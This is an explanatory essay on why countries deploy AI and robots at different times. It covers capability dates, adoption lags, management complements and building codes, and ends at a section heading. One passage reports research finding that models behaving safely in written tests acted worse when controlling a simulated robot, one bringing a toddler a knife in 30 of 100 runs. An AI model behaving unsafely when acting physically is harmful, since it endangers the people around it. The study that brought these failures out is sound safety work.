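# Why countries deploy AI and robots at different times after a capability is first demonstrated

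## What is being dated: demonstration, permission, first service and widespread use

Countries put the same technology to use at different times, sometimes decades apart. Humanoid robots are a current example. Chinese firms make many of them, and the United States has moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots on security grounds, as The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* noted. A factory in Shenzhen can therefore order a robot that a factory in Ohio may soon be unable to buy, even though it would do the same work in both places. The cause in this case is law, but elsewhere it may be low wages, a shortage of technicians, a union contract or an unreliable power supply. People who study the spread of artificial intelligence (AI) and robots disagree about which of these matters most.

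Part of the disagreement comes from mixing up four dates. The frontier capability date is when a system anywhere first performs a task to a stated standard in a public demonstration or test. There is one such date worldwide for each task and standard, but each country has its own dates for permission, first commercial service and widespread use. The permission date is when a country's law first allows people to use the system without a special exemption. First commercial service is when paying customers in that country can first use the system in its intended form. If a company plans to offer a self-driving taxi with nobody at the wheel, a version that still carries a safety driver (a person on board who can take control during testing) does not count.

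The date of widespread use depends on the threshold chosen. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) collects decades of forecasts about household robots. In 1983 a Wall Street analyst put "the real market for personal robots" ten years away. In 2005 South Korea's information minister predicted that every Korean household would have a robot by 2020. Both forecasts failed, but the minister's set a much higher threshold than the analyst's, which required only a market.

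The dates also do not have to come in order. If no rule forbids a machine, it is permitted before anyone builds it. A government can also withdraw permission, as the American move against Chinese robots would do. A service can be on sale for years while few people use it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts AI use above 50% of the population in some countries and probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

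### Why a demonstration is hard to date

The frontier capability date looks like the easy one, since a demonstration happens on a particular day. Two results from November 2026 suggest otherwise.

On 10 November Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presented it as the laboratory's most capable model of this type. DeepMind had tried it with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik on car production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's humanoid, Apollo 2, took loose metal brackets from a bin in the order the line needed them and put them into sorted containers. Another model tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. In what the partners call a proof of concept, the robot succeeded 96% of the time, according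 to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026).

Fifteen days later the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), a test of general-purpose language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Each model wrote and ran code to control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. It practised each of ten household and light industrial tasks five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 test runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came next with 43.

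Whether humanoids became able to do light factory work in November 2026 depends on the success rate required, how much help the robot had, where it worked and what it cost.

A 96% success rate means one failure in 25. If the rate counts single pick-and-pack operations, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports, and if failures are independent, a container that needs ten brackets would be packed correctly only about two times in three ($0.96^{10} \approx 0.66$). 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, how long the task took or how fast the line ran. The number of trials matters because 24 successes in 25 would fit a true rate anywhere from about 80% to almost 100%, while 960 in 1,000 would narrow it to between about 95% and 97%.

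The 61 also averages skills that work with skills the models don't have yet. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor brought to it. No model put any laundry into the washing machine and left it there, and across 90 attempts by all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack. The test therefore supports a frontier capability date of November 2026 for the conveyor job but no date for laundry.

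The date also depends on how reliable a robot must be before a task counts as demonstrated. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (Playground, 2026) tracks five robot benchmarks and measures the share of tasks that the best control program completes at least 80% of the time. That share took a year to rise from 17% to 25%, then reached 43% in three months. An observer who requires 80% success would date many tasks to the autumn of 2026. One who counts a first success would often pick an earlier date, and a plant manager who can tolerate one failure in a thousand would pick a later one. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (量子位, 2026) reports that the robotics company XDOF ran 16 tasks thirty times each on real two-armed robots. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of attempts, compared with 19.6% for its predecessor two months before. The new model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143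 earlier attempts, but a first success is far from the reliability a laundry service would need.

Help is harder to see in a headline number. Apollo 2 worked autonomously, but only after engineers had spent a few weeks on extra training. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) reports that Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, credited that training with a marked improvement and said that performance then dropped only slightly on the real Mercedes line. A plant without such engineers could not repeat the result on the same day. Sometimes the help is a single sentence. *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* (新智元) describes a simulated contest in which models recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly until someone told them to hold the handles. They then lifted it properly with both hands.

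Test conditions also have large effects on results. In the same contest, noise in the camera image lowered every model's score. When the organisers took away feedback about how far a movement had missed its target, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average time rose from 32.5 minutes to 58.3. Models that behave safely in one setting may also not do so in another. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that Anthropic's models nearly always behaved well when they answered written questions about everyday situations, but did much worse when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations. One small model brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed these scenarios to bring out failures, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, but the gap between the written and simulated results is a reason not to date a physical capability from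 a written test.

This is also why the 96% and the 61% can't be ranked against each other. Apollo 2 was trained for one job and did it on working production lines. GPT-6.2 Astra did ten jobs, after five practice runs at each, in rooms that were new to it and where it couldn't break anything real.

Cost also affects when a country deploys a robot. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, tested an earlier GPT model on a real two-armed robot. On the harder of two object-selection tests, the model succeeded 90% of the time, against 30% for conventional control software, at about $5 per episode. Five dollars buys ten minutes of work from someone who earns $30 an hour and 100 minutes from someone who earns $3. A robot with the same success rate may therefore be worth running in a high-wage country and far too expensive in a low-wage one on the same day. Playground found that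 the most capable systems are also the most expensive and that robots remain slow. By its projection, another year of progress at the recent pace would let the best system complete about 90% of the most difficult tasks in one leading real-robot benchmark, at roughly $12 per task.

Some of these ambiguities affect comparisons between countries more than others. A stricter success rate that moves the frontier capability date from 2026 to 2028 shortens every country's delay by two years, so the gap between any two countries stays the same. Ambiguity about cost and conditions is a bigger problem, because wages, engineers and factory floors differ between countries. A demonstration in Sindelfingen may have shown that the robot is ready for use in Germany without settling whether it is ready for use in Kenya.

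### Arriving late and using little

A country can trail others in using a technology by starting late, or by starting on time but using it sparingly. Economists use the term "adoption lag" for the years between a technology's first appearance anywhere and its first real use in a given country. Intensity of use is how widely and heavily the country uses the technology.

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, separated the two with a simple observation about graphs. Plot the logarithm of telephone lines relative to GDP (a country's total output) against time, one curve per country. The curves have much the same shape, and differ mainly in how far right and how far down they sit. In a stylised form,

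$$\ln\left(\frac{\text{use}_c(t)}{\text{GDP}_c(t)}\right) \approx b_c + f(t - D_c),$$

where $f$ is the shape that all countries share, $D_c$ is the adoption lag of country $c$, and $b_c$ reflects its intensity of use. A larger $D_c$ moves the curve to the right. A smaller $b_c$ moves it down. Across 25 technologies from the past two centuries Comin and Mestieri estimate an average lag of 42 years.

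Data from a single year cannot distinguish the two. The invented figures below show machines per 10,000 workers in three countries with equal income.

| Years after invention | Leading country | Five years late, then equal use | On time, but half the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 10 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| 15 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| 20 | 100 | 80 | 50 |

In year 15 both trailing countries have 40 machines and appear equally far behind. Five years later the late starter has 80 and the light user has 50. Their growth rates distinguish them, because growth is fast early on and then slows, and the late starter is still in the fast phase.

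The remedies also differ. Lifting a ban might shorten a lag, but it does little in a country where the machines are legal and unused. The problem there is more likely a missing complement, something a technology needs to be worth using, such as trained staff, data, reorganised work or reliable power. Comin and Mestieri give the example of roads, without which cars and trucks are of limited use. They also list access to credit, and interest groups that use politics to hold a technology back, but deliberately take no position on which of these frictions matters most.

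Their model defines the lag as the age of the newest version in use and holds it fixed for each country and technology, so a country that starts ten years late stays ten years behind on every later version. That seems reasonable for steel mills, but it may fit software such as AI badly, since a developer can update every copy in the world on the same night.

### Which obstacle sets the date

A lag measures the whole delay but doesn't show what caused it. A country usually faces several obstacles at once, and the length of the delay depends heavily on whether it works through them at the same time or one after another.

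Suppose that before delivery robots can run in some country, parliament needs 3 years to change the law, employers and unions need 2 years to reach a deal, and builders need 4 years to put in the infrastructure. If all three start together, the delay is the longest of them:

$$\max(3, 2, 4) = 4 \text{ years}.$$

Infrastructure is then the binding constraint, meaning the last obstacle to be cleared, so deployment comes sooner only if the infrastructure is finished sooner. Passing the law in one year instead of three would not bring deployment forward. If the builders finished in two years instead of four, the delay would fall only to three years, because the law would then be the binding constraint.

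If each step has to wait for the one before, the delay is the sum:

$$3 + 2 + 4 = 9 \text{ years}.$$

Now every reform counts, and a law that passes two years sooner brings the robots two years forward.

Real cases probably mix the two. Investors may refuse to pay for infrastructure until they know the law, while labour talks continue at the same time. The delay is then $3 + 4 = 7$ years. Any time saved on the law shortens the delay by the same amount, but faster labour talks don't shorten it.

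A country may legalise a machine early and still get it late because a slower obstacle was delaying it at the same time, so the late arrival does not show that law is unimportant. Surveys can mislead in a similar way, because firms that face three obstacles at once will truthfully name all three, even though only the slowest is delaying deployment.

### Five explanations and their predictions

Five explanations compete over which obstacle usually binds, and each implies a different order of countries.

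If the timing of adoption depends on skills, management and infrastructure, the first countries to adopt should be those with well-run firms, trained workers and reliable power, wherever the machine was invented. If it depends on laws, approvals and building codes, wealth should matter less than regulation, and a middle-income country with quick approvals could overtake a richer one with slow approvals. If it depends on wages, ageing and union power, countries with expensive or scarce labour should adopt first. The effect of unions is less clear, because a strong union raises the wages that a robot would save but can also oppose the robot's use.

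If war and strategic rivalry explain the differences in timing, countries that are fighting, or that fear a rival, will deploy first, above all in military uses, and will shut out the rival's machines even where those are cheaper. The last view is that national gaps will soon shrink, so that although some country will always be first, the others will follow so closely that the order hardly matters.

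## The view that adoption waits for skills, management and infrastructure

On this view, late countries face no special obstacle. They are taking years to reorganise around a new tool, as firms and countries did with earlier large technologies, and some are faster than others. People who hold this view can still think AI is powerful. They expect its power to affect what a country can eventually do with it, while skills, management and infrastructure affect how soon the country can do it.

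The best-known current version of this view is Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. It distinguishes invention, which is making a new method or model, from innovation, which turns it into a useful product, and diffusion, the wider social process of adopting that product. In an example from a review on the legal site Jotwell, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms widely adopt the tool. In a later reply to critics, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor split diffusion into the time individuals take to learn a tool and the organisational or legal changes that many people have to agree on. Those agreements can stall for decades. For example, air traffic control still runs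 on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain.

In this framework, the gaps between countries arise at the last stage, diffusion. A laboratory only has to invent a model once, and developers can often sell a product built on it in dozens of countries within days, but every hospital, ministry and firm has to adopt it separately. In a conversation that O'Reilly published, Narayanan complained that people pay too much attention to AI companies and too little to the other companies that will have to deploy AI.

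Narayanan and Kapoor answer the apparent counterexample of ChatGPT's growth by arguing that "deployment is not diffusion". They consider how many people can open a tool less important than how many use it, for how long and for what. In 2025, almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. Use has grown quickly since. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) cites surveys in which the share of American workers using generative AI (which produces text, images or code on request) rose from 26% in late 2024 to 43% in early 2026. Electricity took far longer to spread that widely. But most of this use is light. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that users in seven rich countries spend about three hours a week with AI at work.

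Even if AI's effects are gradual at first, that does not show that AI is continuous with past technologies, as oliviahelens argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems begin to improve their own design. They also hold that a breakthrough tomorrow should not weaken anyone's belief in their thesis, because it concerns how fast people adopt AI, not how fast AI improves. If so, only data on adoption can test the thesis.

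### Why factories were slow to gain from electric motors

The usual historical precedent comes from the Stanford economist Paul David, who compared the delayed productivity gains from computers with those from electricity. In 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive in American factories, according to Buteau's *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*. Their share did not reach half until the 1920s, when factory productivity accelerated.

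A steam factory had one engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. Many owners who switched to electricity at first replaced the engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts, which changed little. The bigger gain came from putting a small motor on each machine. The owner could then arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest, but the new layout often required a different building. Newport stresses in *On the Dynamo and Email* that the change to individual motors took decades. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes David, who blames the delay on "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants".

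An example with invented numbers shows why it made sense to wait. Suppose a steam plant costs $100 per unit of output to run, an electric plant costs $80, and building and equipping a new plant of either kind adds $30 per unit. Someone building from scratch chooses electricity, at $110 instead of $130. Someone who already owns a steam plant keeps it, because running it costs $100 and switching to a new electric plant would cost $110. Electric plants then spread only as fast as old plants wear out or industries expand.

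Serviceable old plant is most common in countries that industrialised early, so a country building its first factories could overtake them. This complicates the view that David's history usually supports, because latecomers have the advantage on this one point even though skills and infrastructure favour rich countries.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2025) describes the same pattern for steam, whose gains in the nineteenth century came only after 1830, and for computers, whose gains came once firms reorganized their administration. Whether AI will follow depends on whether it is also a "general-purpose" technology, meaning one that spreads widely, sets off further inventions and keeps improving. Baily, Kane and colleagues (2026) find suggestive evidence that generative AI is. The analogy with electricity is weakest on buildings, because a firm can subscribe to a chatbot without altering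 its premises. It does have to replace procedures, computer systems and habits. These may be quicker to replace than a building, although air traffic control suggests that they sometimes stay in place longer.

### What a working tool needs before it pays

Suppose an insurer gives its staff an AI tool for drafting letters about claims, and each claim takes ten hours of work, two of them spent drafting. If the tool halves drafting time, the insurer saves one hour per claim, and even instant drafting would save only two. The customer may notice no difference if the letter still waits three days for a supervisor's signature. Narayanan and Kapoor say they repeatedly see that the parts of a workflow that AI speeds up are unlikely to be the bottleneck, because earlier software already provided much of the available gain.

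To save more, the insurer has to use the tool in the other eight hours. The tool then needs the claim files, which may sit in several systems that cannot exchange records. Staff need enough training to notice when it has misread a policy. Someone has to decide who is responsible for a wrong payment, or no manager will let the tool approve payments. The insurer also has to drop the second signature, or the queue will remain. Any one of these changes achieves little alone, and letting the tool act without good files is dangerous. *The Deployment Wall* (Costa, 2026) lists similar obstacles, including data, access rights, governance and staff habits. Its list is more useful than its figures for how many projects fail at each stage, because the figures are only illustrative and Costa works for a technology-services firm.

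An experiment in Kenya comes closer to showing that the benefits of AI depend on a complementary skill. As Bick and colleagues describe it, researchers gave a random selection of entrepreneurs an AI business adviser. Revenue rose by 15% among those whose businesses had been doing well and fell by 10% among those whose businesses had been doing badly. The researchers attributed the difference to which recommendations the entrepreneurs chose to follow, not to the advice they received. The struggling entrepreneurs seem to have lacked the judgement to choose well among the recommendations, and the tool did not supply it.

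The disruption of reorganising also affects when and how firms adopt. Sadun (2026), in *Discussion of Mind the Gap*, argues that firms face much of this disruption, including resistance from experts whose knowledge loses value, whether they change a little or a lot. They therefore tend to wait and then make large changes all at once. Sadun expects this to produce longer delays, sharper transitions and wider differences between countries than standard models of diffusion predict.

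### Jobs, computers and training

If complements matter, national use of AI should follow the kind of work people do and how well equipped they are to do it with AI. Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, tested the first half of that. They started with an exposure score for each occupation, which estimates how much of its work current AI can do or assist, and averaged the scores over each country's workforce:

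$$n_i = \frac{\sum_j c_{ij}\, e_j}{\sum_j c_{ij}}$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is the number of people in country $i$ who work in occupation $j$, and $e_j$ is that occupation's score. A country with half its workers in jobs that score 0.4 and half in jobs that score 0.2 gets 0.3. The result is called national occupational exposure. Across 141 countries, it ranges from 0.14 in Burundi, where most people farm, to 0.37 in Luxembourg, where many work in finance.

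Murugan and colleagues then checked these scores against national usage figures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The table gives each model's $R^2$, the share of the variation between countries that the model statistically accounts for.

| Measure of use | Countries | Exposure alone | White-collar share alone | Income alone | White-collar share and income | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
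| Claude use per working-age person | 114 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Rank by ChatGPT use per person | 88 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Share of working-age people using generative AI | 106 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Exposure predicts national use well, but so do two much simpler variables. The share of workers in white-collar jobs predicts it slightly better on all three measures, and income predicts it better on two. Exposure adds almost nothing to a model that already contains both, which is unsurprising because the white-collar share alone accounts for 91% of the variation in exposure.

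The exposure scores also don't explain the most discussed gap. The United States scores 0.323, below Britain (0.329), Germany (0.333), Sweden (0.334) and the Netherlands (0.339), yet Bick and colleagues found that American workers use AI more than workers in any of those four countries. Something other than the mix of jobs must therefore explain the difference between the United States and Germany, even if the mix of jobs may explain the difference between Luxembourg and Burundi.

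Henseke looked for other influences on adoption within Europe, using face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 countries in 2024. About 12% used AI tools such as ChatGPT at work, ranging from under 3% in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg. Use rose from 1.5% in the fifth of occupations least exposed to AI to nearly 25% in the most exposed fifth. The strength of that link varied widely between countries, and in Romania and Portugal even people in highly exposed jobs rarely used AI.

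The link was strongest in countries where many people use a computer almost all the time at work (a correlation of 0.88). Among countries with similar computer use, it was stronger where more workers had recently received training (0.49) and where jobs involved more abstract thinking (0.41). GDP per worker made no difference (0.04), and neither did the share of workers with higher education. This is some of the best evidence that complements matter more than wealth. But it covers only 35 countries, and computer use partly depends on wealth, so comparing countries with similar computer use also removes some of the effect of wealth.

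Henseke also found no detectable effect of AI adoption on whether workers gained or lost tasks. This is consistent with an early phase like the one in David's history, when people fit a new tool into old routines, but also with AI not mattering much.

### The gap between the United States and Europe

Bick and colleagues surveyed workers in the United States and six European countries in 2025 and 2026. In the second round, 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 32% of European workers. Price probably doesn't explain the gap, because a ChatGPT subscription costs $20 a month in the United States and about €20 plus tax in Europe, and the basic version is free in all seven countries.

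American firms appear to use AI more than European firms do, but the size of the gap is less certain. In a survey of executives, 78% of American firms and 65% of German ones used AI. In government surveys limited to AI used in producing goods and services, the figures were 7% for American firms and 4% for firms in the European Union.

Bick and colleagues estimated that about 55% of the gap in AI use between American and European workers would disappear if Europe had the American mix of ages, education, occupations, industries and firm sizes. When they added whether employers encourage staff to use AI, that factor alone accounted for 80% of the whole gap. The two percentages overlap, presumably because the kinds of firms that are more common in the United States are also more likely to encourage AI use. Among workers whose employers offered neither AI tools nor AI training, 47% of those encouraged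 to use AI did so, compared with 10% of those who were not encouraged.

Workers use AI more where employers reward good performance and act on poor performance. An increase of one standard deviation on an index of such practices is associated with a rate of use 9.6 percentage points higher. But the index does not predict any further difference in use once Bick and colleagues account for encouragement, tools and training. Good management, if it matters, seems to work by leading firms to promote AI. Henseke summarises this as evidence that personnel management accounts for most of the gap, which is a broader claim than the finding supports.

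It is also unclear whether encouragement raises AI use. An employer may encourage AI because staff already use it, and staff who use it may be more likely to remember the encouragement. Even if encouragement does raise use, something must explain why American employers offer more of it. Sadun asks whether the difference reflects friction inside European firms, such as poor information and resistance to change, or a sensible response to European labour rules, regulation and skills. If it is a sensible response, the legal and labour explanations account for part of that 80%.

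One survey finding supports the management explanation: Americans use AI more than Europeans only in workplaces with more than ten employees, and smaller workplaces have little organisation to change. The finding isn't decisive, because employment rules often spare small firms too. Research on computers and software in the 1990s and 2000s gives better evidence. As Bick and colleagues recount, economists found that American firms, including their establishments in Europe, were better managed, and that management accounted for most of the extra return they got from the technology. An American-owned office in Europe hires under European law and in a European labour market, so neither can easily explain its advantage over its neighbours. The parent company may bring money and software as well as managers, but comparing such offices with their neighbours is still a fairer test than comparing whole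 countries.

Demirer (2026), in *Discussion of “Mind the Gap”*, points out that Europe has lagged behind the United States before, by four to six years in shop scanners and barcodes, five in video streaming and five in self-driving taxis. Similar delays for such different products suggest a general cause. However, the taxi example compares the start of American commercial service with the year Germany authorised the vehicles, whereas a fair comparison would use the same milestone for both countries.

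### Delays in medical AI

This view seems most clearly right in medicine. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 estimates that medical AI may need another three to five years after it succeeds in research. A hospital has to connect the system to its patient records, train staff to use it and decide who is responsible when it makes a mistake.

Doctors take up AI more readily where less is at stake. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but the survey counted uses such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Delaying adoption can mean missing large gains. In one study that Bick and colleagues cite, an AI diagnostic tool roughly doubled the number of scans each radiologist handled in a month, with no change in mortality.

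The estimate of three to five years is less useful for explaining differences between countries. If every country took four years, there would be no gap. A gap appears only if hospitals prepare or regulators decide faster in some countries than in others, and the estimate does not separate preparation time from regulatory time.

### From correlation to cause, and from chatbots to robots

Rich countries tend to have more office work, more computers, more training, better-managed firms and higher wages, so it is hard to separate the effects of these factors by comparing countries. An hour that AI saves is worth more where wages are high, so the labour-cost explanation predicts much the same pattern of AI use. To separate the effects, researchers would have to change one factor and leave the others alone, for instance by paying for training in randomly chosen firms in a country where few people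 use AI. The Kenyan experiment randomised the tool but not its recipients' skill. A government therefore cannot tell from these correlations whether doubling its training budget would make firms adopt AI sooner, or by how much.

Chatbot use is also weak evidence about robots. Murugan and colleagues built a score that subtracts the physical demands of a country's jobs from their mental demands, and it reproduces national exposure almost perfectly ($R^2$ of 0.97). The countries with low exposure are therefore those with the most physical work, which is the work robots would do. Luxembourg has the highest exposure because so many of its people work in finance, which is no reason to expect it to lead in adopting humanoid robots.

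The argument about complements may apply to robots better than the data do. A robot needs floor space, steady power, spare parts and a nearby technician, none of which a software update can provide. Even Apollo 2 needed a few weeks of extra training from engineers before it could sort brackets for Mercedes. If that is typical, the first countries to use humanoids widely should be those whose factories already run many robots, whatever their share of office workers.

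## The view that laws, approvals and building codes set the date

A country may have the technicians, power and money for a machine and still not use it, because the law forbids it or because it is unclear whether the law allows it. People who hold this view think engineers often finish a machine and then wait for permission to use it. They can point to cases where a company sold a service in one country years before the law in another allowed it.

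The longest record of evidence on this view comes from building codes, which economists have studied for decades. Thousands of local governments in the United States have applied their own versions, so researchers can compare places that share a language, a currency and most of their technology but differ in what they permit.

### How rules hold up a machine that works

Legislators wrote many safety rules when only a person could do the job, and placed the duties on that person. A driver must hold a licence, and a pilot must watch for other aircraft. A machine may do the task safely and still have no legal way to comply. Regulators sometimes require a person to watch each machine, which makes it legal but removes most of the saving. Suppose a drone delivery takes 20 minutes and a remote pilot costs $30 an hour. With one pilot per drone, labour costs $10 per delivery. If one pilot may supervise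 20 drones at once, labour costs 50 cents per delivery.

The form of a rule also matters. A prescriptive rule specifies the materials and methods a builder must use, while a performance rule specifies the result, such as the load a roof must bear. In the 1960s Gwinnett County, Georgia, refused permits for houses that Kingsberry Homes shipped from its factories as panels. The county's code required half-inch plywood in the roof and either plywood or diagonal timbers to brace the corners, but Kingsberry used three-eighths-inch plywood in the roof and fibreboard bracing. The court ruled for Kingsberry, finding the thinner plywood equivalent and the fibreboard stronger than the timber bracing that the county accepted, according to *Local Building Codes and the Use of Cost-Saving Methods* (Duke, 1988), a staff report to the US Federal Trade Commission. Under a performance rule, Kingsberry's test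 results might have settled the matter without a lawsuit.

Performance rules also burden builders, who have to prove that an unusual method works. Duke notes that some inspectors accept an engineer's stamp, while others demand so much evidence that the new method is no longer profitable.

That cost grows when a builder has to get the same product approved in every town. Suppose a new wall system saves $10,000 a house and each town's approval costs $50,000. A company that builds four houses in each of 50 towns saves $2 million but spends $2.5 million on approvals. If it needed only one national approval, at $500,000, it would come out $1.5 million ahead. The United States has roughly 20,000 local governments, according to *How housing regulation holds back innovation* (Burnett, 2026). In Utah, about 250 of them handled approvals of modular homes, which arrive from a factory in large finished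 sections, until the state adopted a single standard under one agency.

Unclear liability can delay a machine that no law forbids, and a comparison of national statutes would miss this kind of delay. An inspector who approves a wall that later collapses may be sued, but gets no share of the savings if it stands. *Building Codes and Housing* (Listokin and Hattis, 2005) lists fear of liability among the reasons inspectors apply the code strictly even where they could properly allow an exception. Builders are cautious for similar reasons. *Overcoming Barriers to Innovation in the Home Building Industry* (Boland, Minster and colleagues, 2022) found them as reluctant to take on the extra risk of new products in 2021 as an earlier study had in 2005.

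### Who decides which building methods are legal

If building codes reflected only physical safety, towns with similar weather and soil should permit much the same things. In *Regulatory Barriers to the Diffusion of Innovation*, Oster and Quigley (1977) tested for other influences by examining whether a range of American localities permitted four building innovations in 1970, and when each had done so. The education of the chief building official, the extent of unionisation and the relative size of local housebuilding firms all affected how the innovations spread.

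An educated official may be a better judge of safety. The link with unionisation is harder to explain that way, since a beam is equally strong whether or not the workers are unionised. *Market Power and Regulation* gives a political explanation. A carpenters' union gains from opposing code changes that save labour, while builders usually gain from liberal codes. The public takes little notice, perhaps because codes are technical and hard to see.

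Manufacturers have also used codes against competitors. Duke cites a case in which the courts held that the largest American producer of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, had kept plastic conduit out of the 1981 edition of the National Electrical Code. The 1984 edition allowed it only in buildings of up to three floors, and the 1987 edition allowed it in all buildings. Approval took longer for plastic drainpipe, which had been on the market for 18 years before any of the associations that write model codes, the templates that states and cities adopt, approved it. A federal housing agency had accepted it six years earlier.

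These cases support the legal explanation but also make it harder to separate from the competing ones. If a union delays a machine by lobbying a code committee, the law directly causes the delay, but the union is the reason for the law. Deploying the machine sooner would then require overcoming the union's opposition before the code could be changed.

### Small builders and expensive machines

A rule can slow the adoption of a technology it doesn't regulate directly. D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues (2023), in *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?*, argue that American land-use controls did this by keeping builders small. In their model, larger projects are less likely to win approval, so builders propose smaller ones. A manager can supervise two sites of 100 houses more easily than 100 sites of two, so firms shrink along with their projects. Smaller firms have fewer houses over which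 to spread the cost of new technology, so they invest less in it.

A simplified version shows how strong the effect can be. Let the chance that a project of $s$ houses wins approval be $1 - s/m$, where $m$ is the size at which approval becomes impossible. The expected number of houses is

$$s\left(1 - \frac{s}{m}\right),$$

which is highest when $s = m/2$. In a lenient city with $m = 200$, the builder proposes 100 houses, wins half the time and expects 50 houses per project. In a strict city with $m = 50$, the builder proposes 25 and expects 12.5. If each builder can manage two projects a year, they expect 100 houses and 25. A construction robot that costs $500,000 a year and saves $10,000 a house pays for itself at 50 houses. The builder in the lenient city buys one and the builder in the strict city doesn't, although the robot is equally legal in both.

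The history of American home building fits this view reasonably well. The number of homes started per construction worker in the United States stayed flat from 1900 to the 1930s, rose steeply until about 1970 and then fell sharply, at about the time land-use controls spread. Patents per employee in construction and manufacturing moved together through the 1950s and diverged after 1970. Home builders with 500 or more employees produce four times as many homes per employee as those with fewer than 20. Yet two-fifths of the people who build single-family houses work in firms with fewer than five employees, compared with 2% in manufacturing.

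Revenue per construction employee is a little over 5% lower where land-use rules are stricter by about the difference between Atlanta and San Francisco. That is small compared with the 40% fall in construction productivity between 1970 and 2000 that D'Amico and colleagues set out to explain. Comparing places could miss much of the damage, because a tool that nobody invents is missing from both cities. D'Amico and colleagues also estimate that residential builders would be about 60% more productive if they had the same mix of firm sizes as manufacturing. This estimate assumes that half of the link between firm size and productivity is causal. Part of the link runs the other way, because productive firms tend to grow.

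Zoning also differs from the technical building code. A government could write ideal rules for robot-built houses and still get few of these houses if no local builder is large enough to buy the robot.

### Factory-built houses in the United States and Japan

The most cited national gap in construction is between the United States and Japan. Burnett reports that modular homes make up about 3% of single-family houses built in the United States each year, while more than 28% of housing built in Japan is modular. She attributes Japan's higher share to its streamlined approvals. Japan has long used housing system certification, in which officials assess a company's whole production system once, and the houses it produces then go through a shorter approval process.

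The American percentage covers only single-family houses, while the Japanese one covers housing in general. Definitions of factory building also vary. Maduka, Ghosh and Bigelow (2025), in *Challenges to Offsite Construction Due to Jurisdictional Regulations*, include factory-made wall and roof panels as well as whole modules, but leave out "manufactured homes", an American category with its own national code. Listokin and Hattis count all three as factory-produced housing. Whether manufactured homes are counted matters a great deal, because in the late 1990s the two largest makers each built 60,000 of them. The gap between the two countries is probably real, since Maduka and colleagues also describe American use of offsite construction as low compared with Japan, Sweden and Singapore. Its size is much less certain, and so is how much of it is due to regulation.

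Maduka and colleagues interviewed nine inspectors and contractors in Oklahoma to see how the delays arise. Offsite projects often went through several more layers of inspection than ordinary projects, and needed extra certificates. Independent inspectors could help only if Oklahoma had certified them. The inspectors said they did not oppose factory building, though the three building inspectors had little experience of it. Two contractors avoided problems by agreeing with officials at the start whether inspections would take place at the factory or on the site. Nine interviews in one state are not enough to establish how much time is lost.

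Manufactured homes are the best American evidence that one clear rule can speed adoption. A survey in the late 1960s found that differing local codes were the main obstacle for companies that made houses in factories. Congress then created a national code for these homes, which took effect in 1976 and overrode the local ones. Listokin and Hattis argue that the industry's output in the late 1990s would have been impossible without the national code. They also cite a finding that a 2,000-square-foot manufactured home cost 61% as much as a comparable house built on site.

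The national code also kept part of the design from changing. In June 2026 it still required a permanent chassis for towing, although most of these houses never move after installation.

Modular homes may now get some of the same uniformity. The 2027 editions of the main American model codes will refer to common standards for offsite construction and inspection, according to the National Association of Home Builders' *2027 Building Codes Finalized* (2026). States and cities decide whether to adopt those editions and can amend them.

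### Printed houses in three countries

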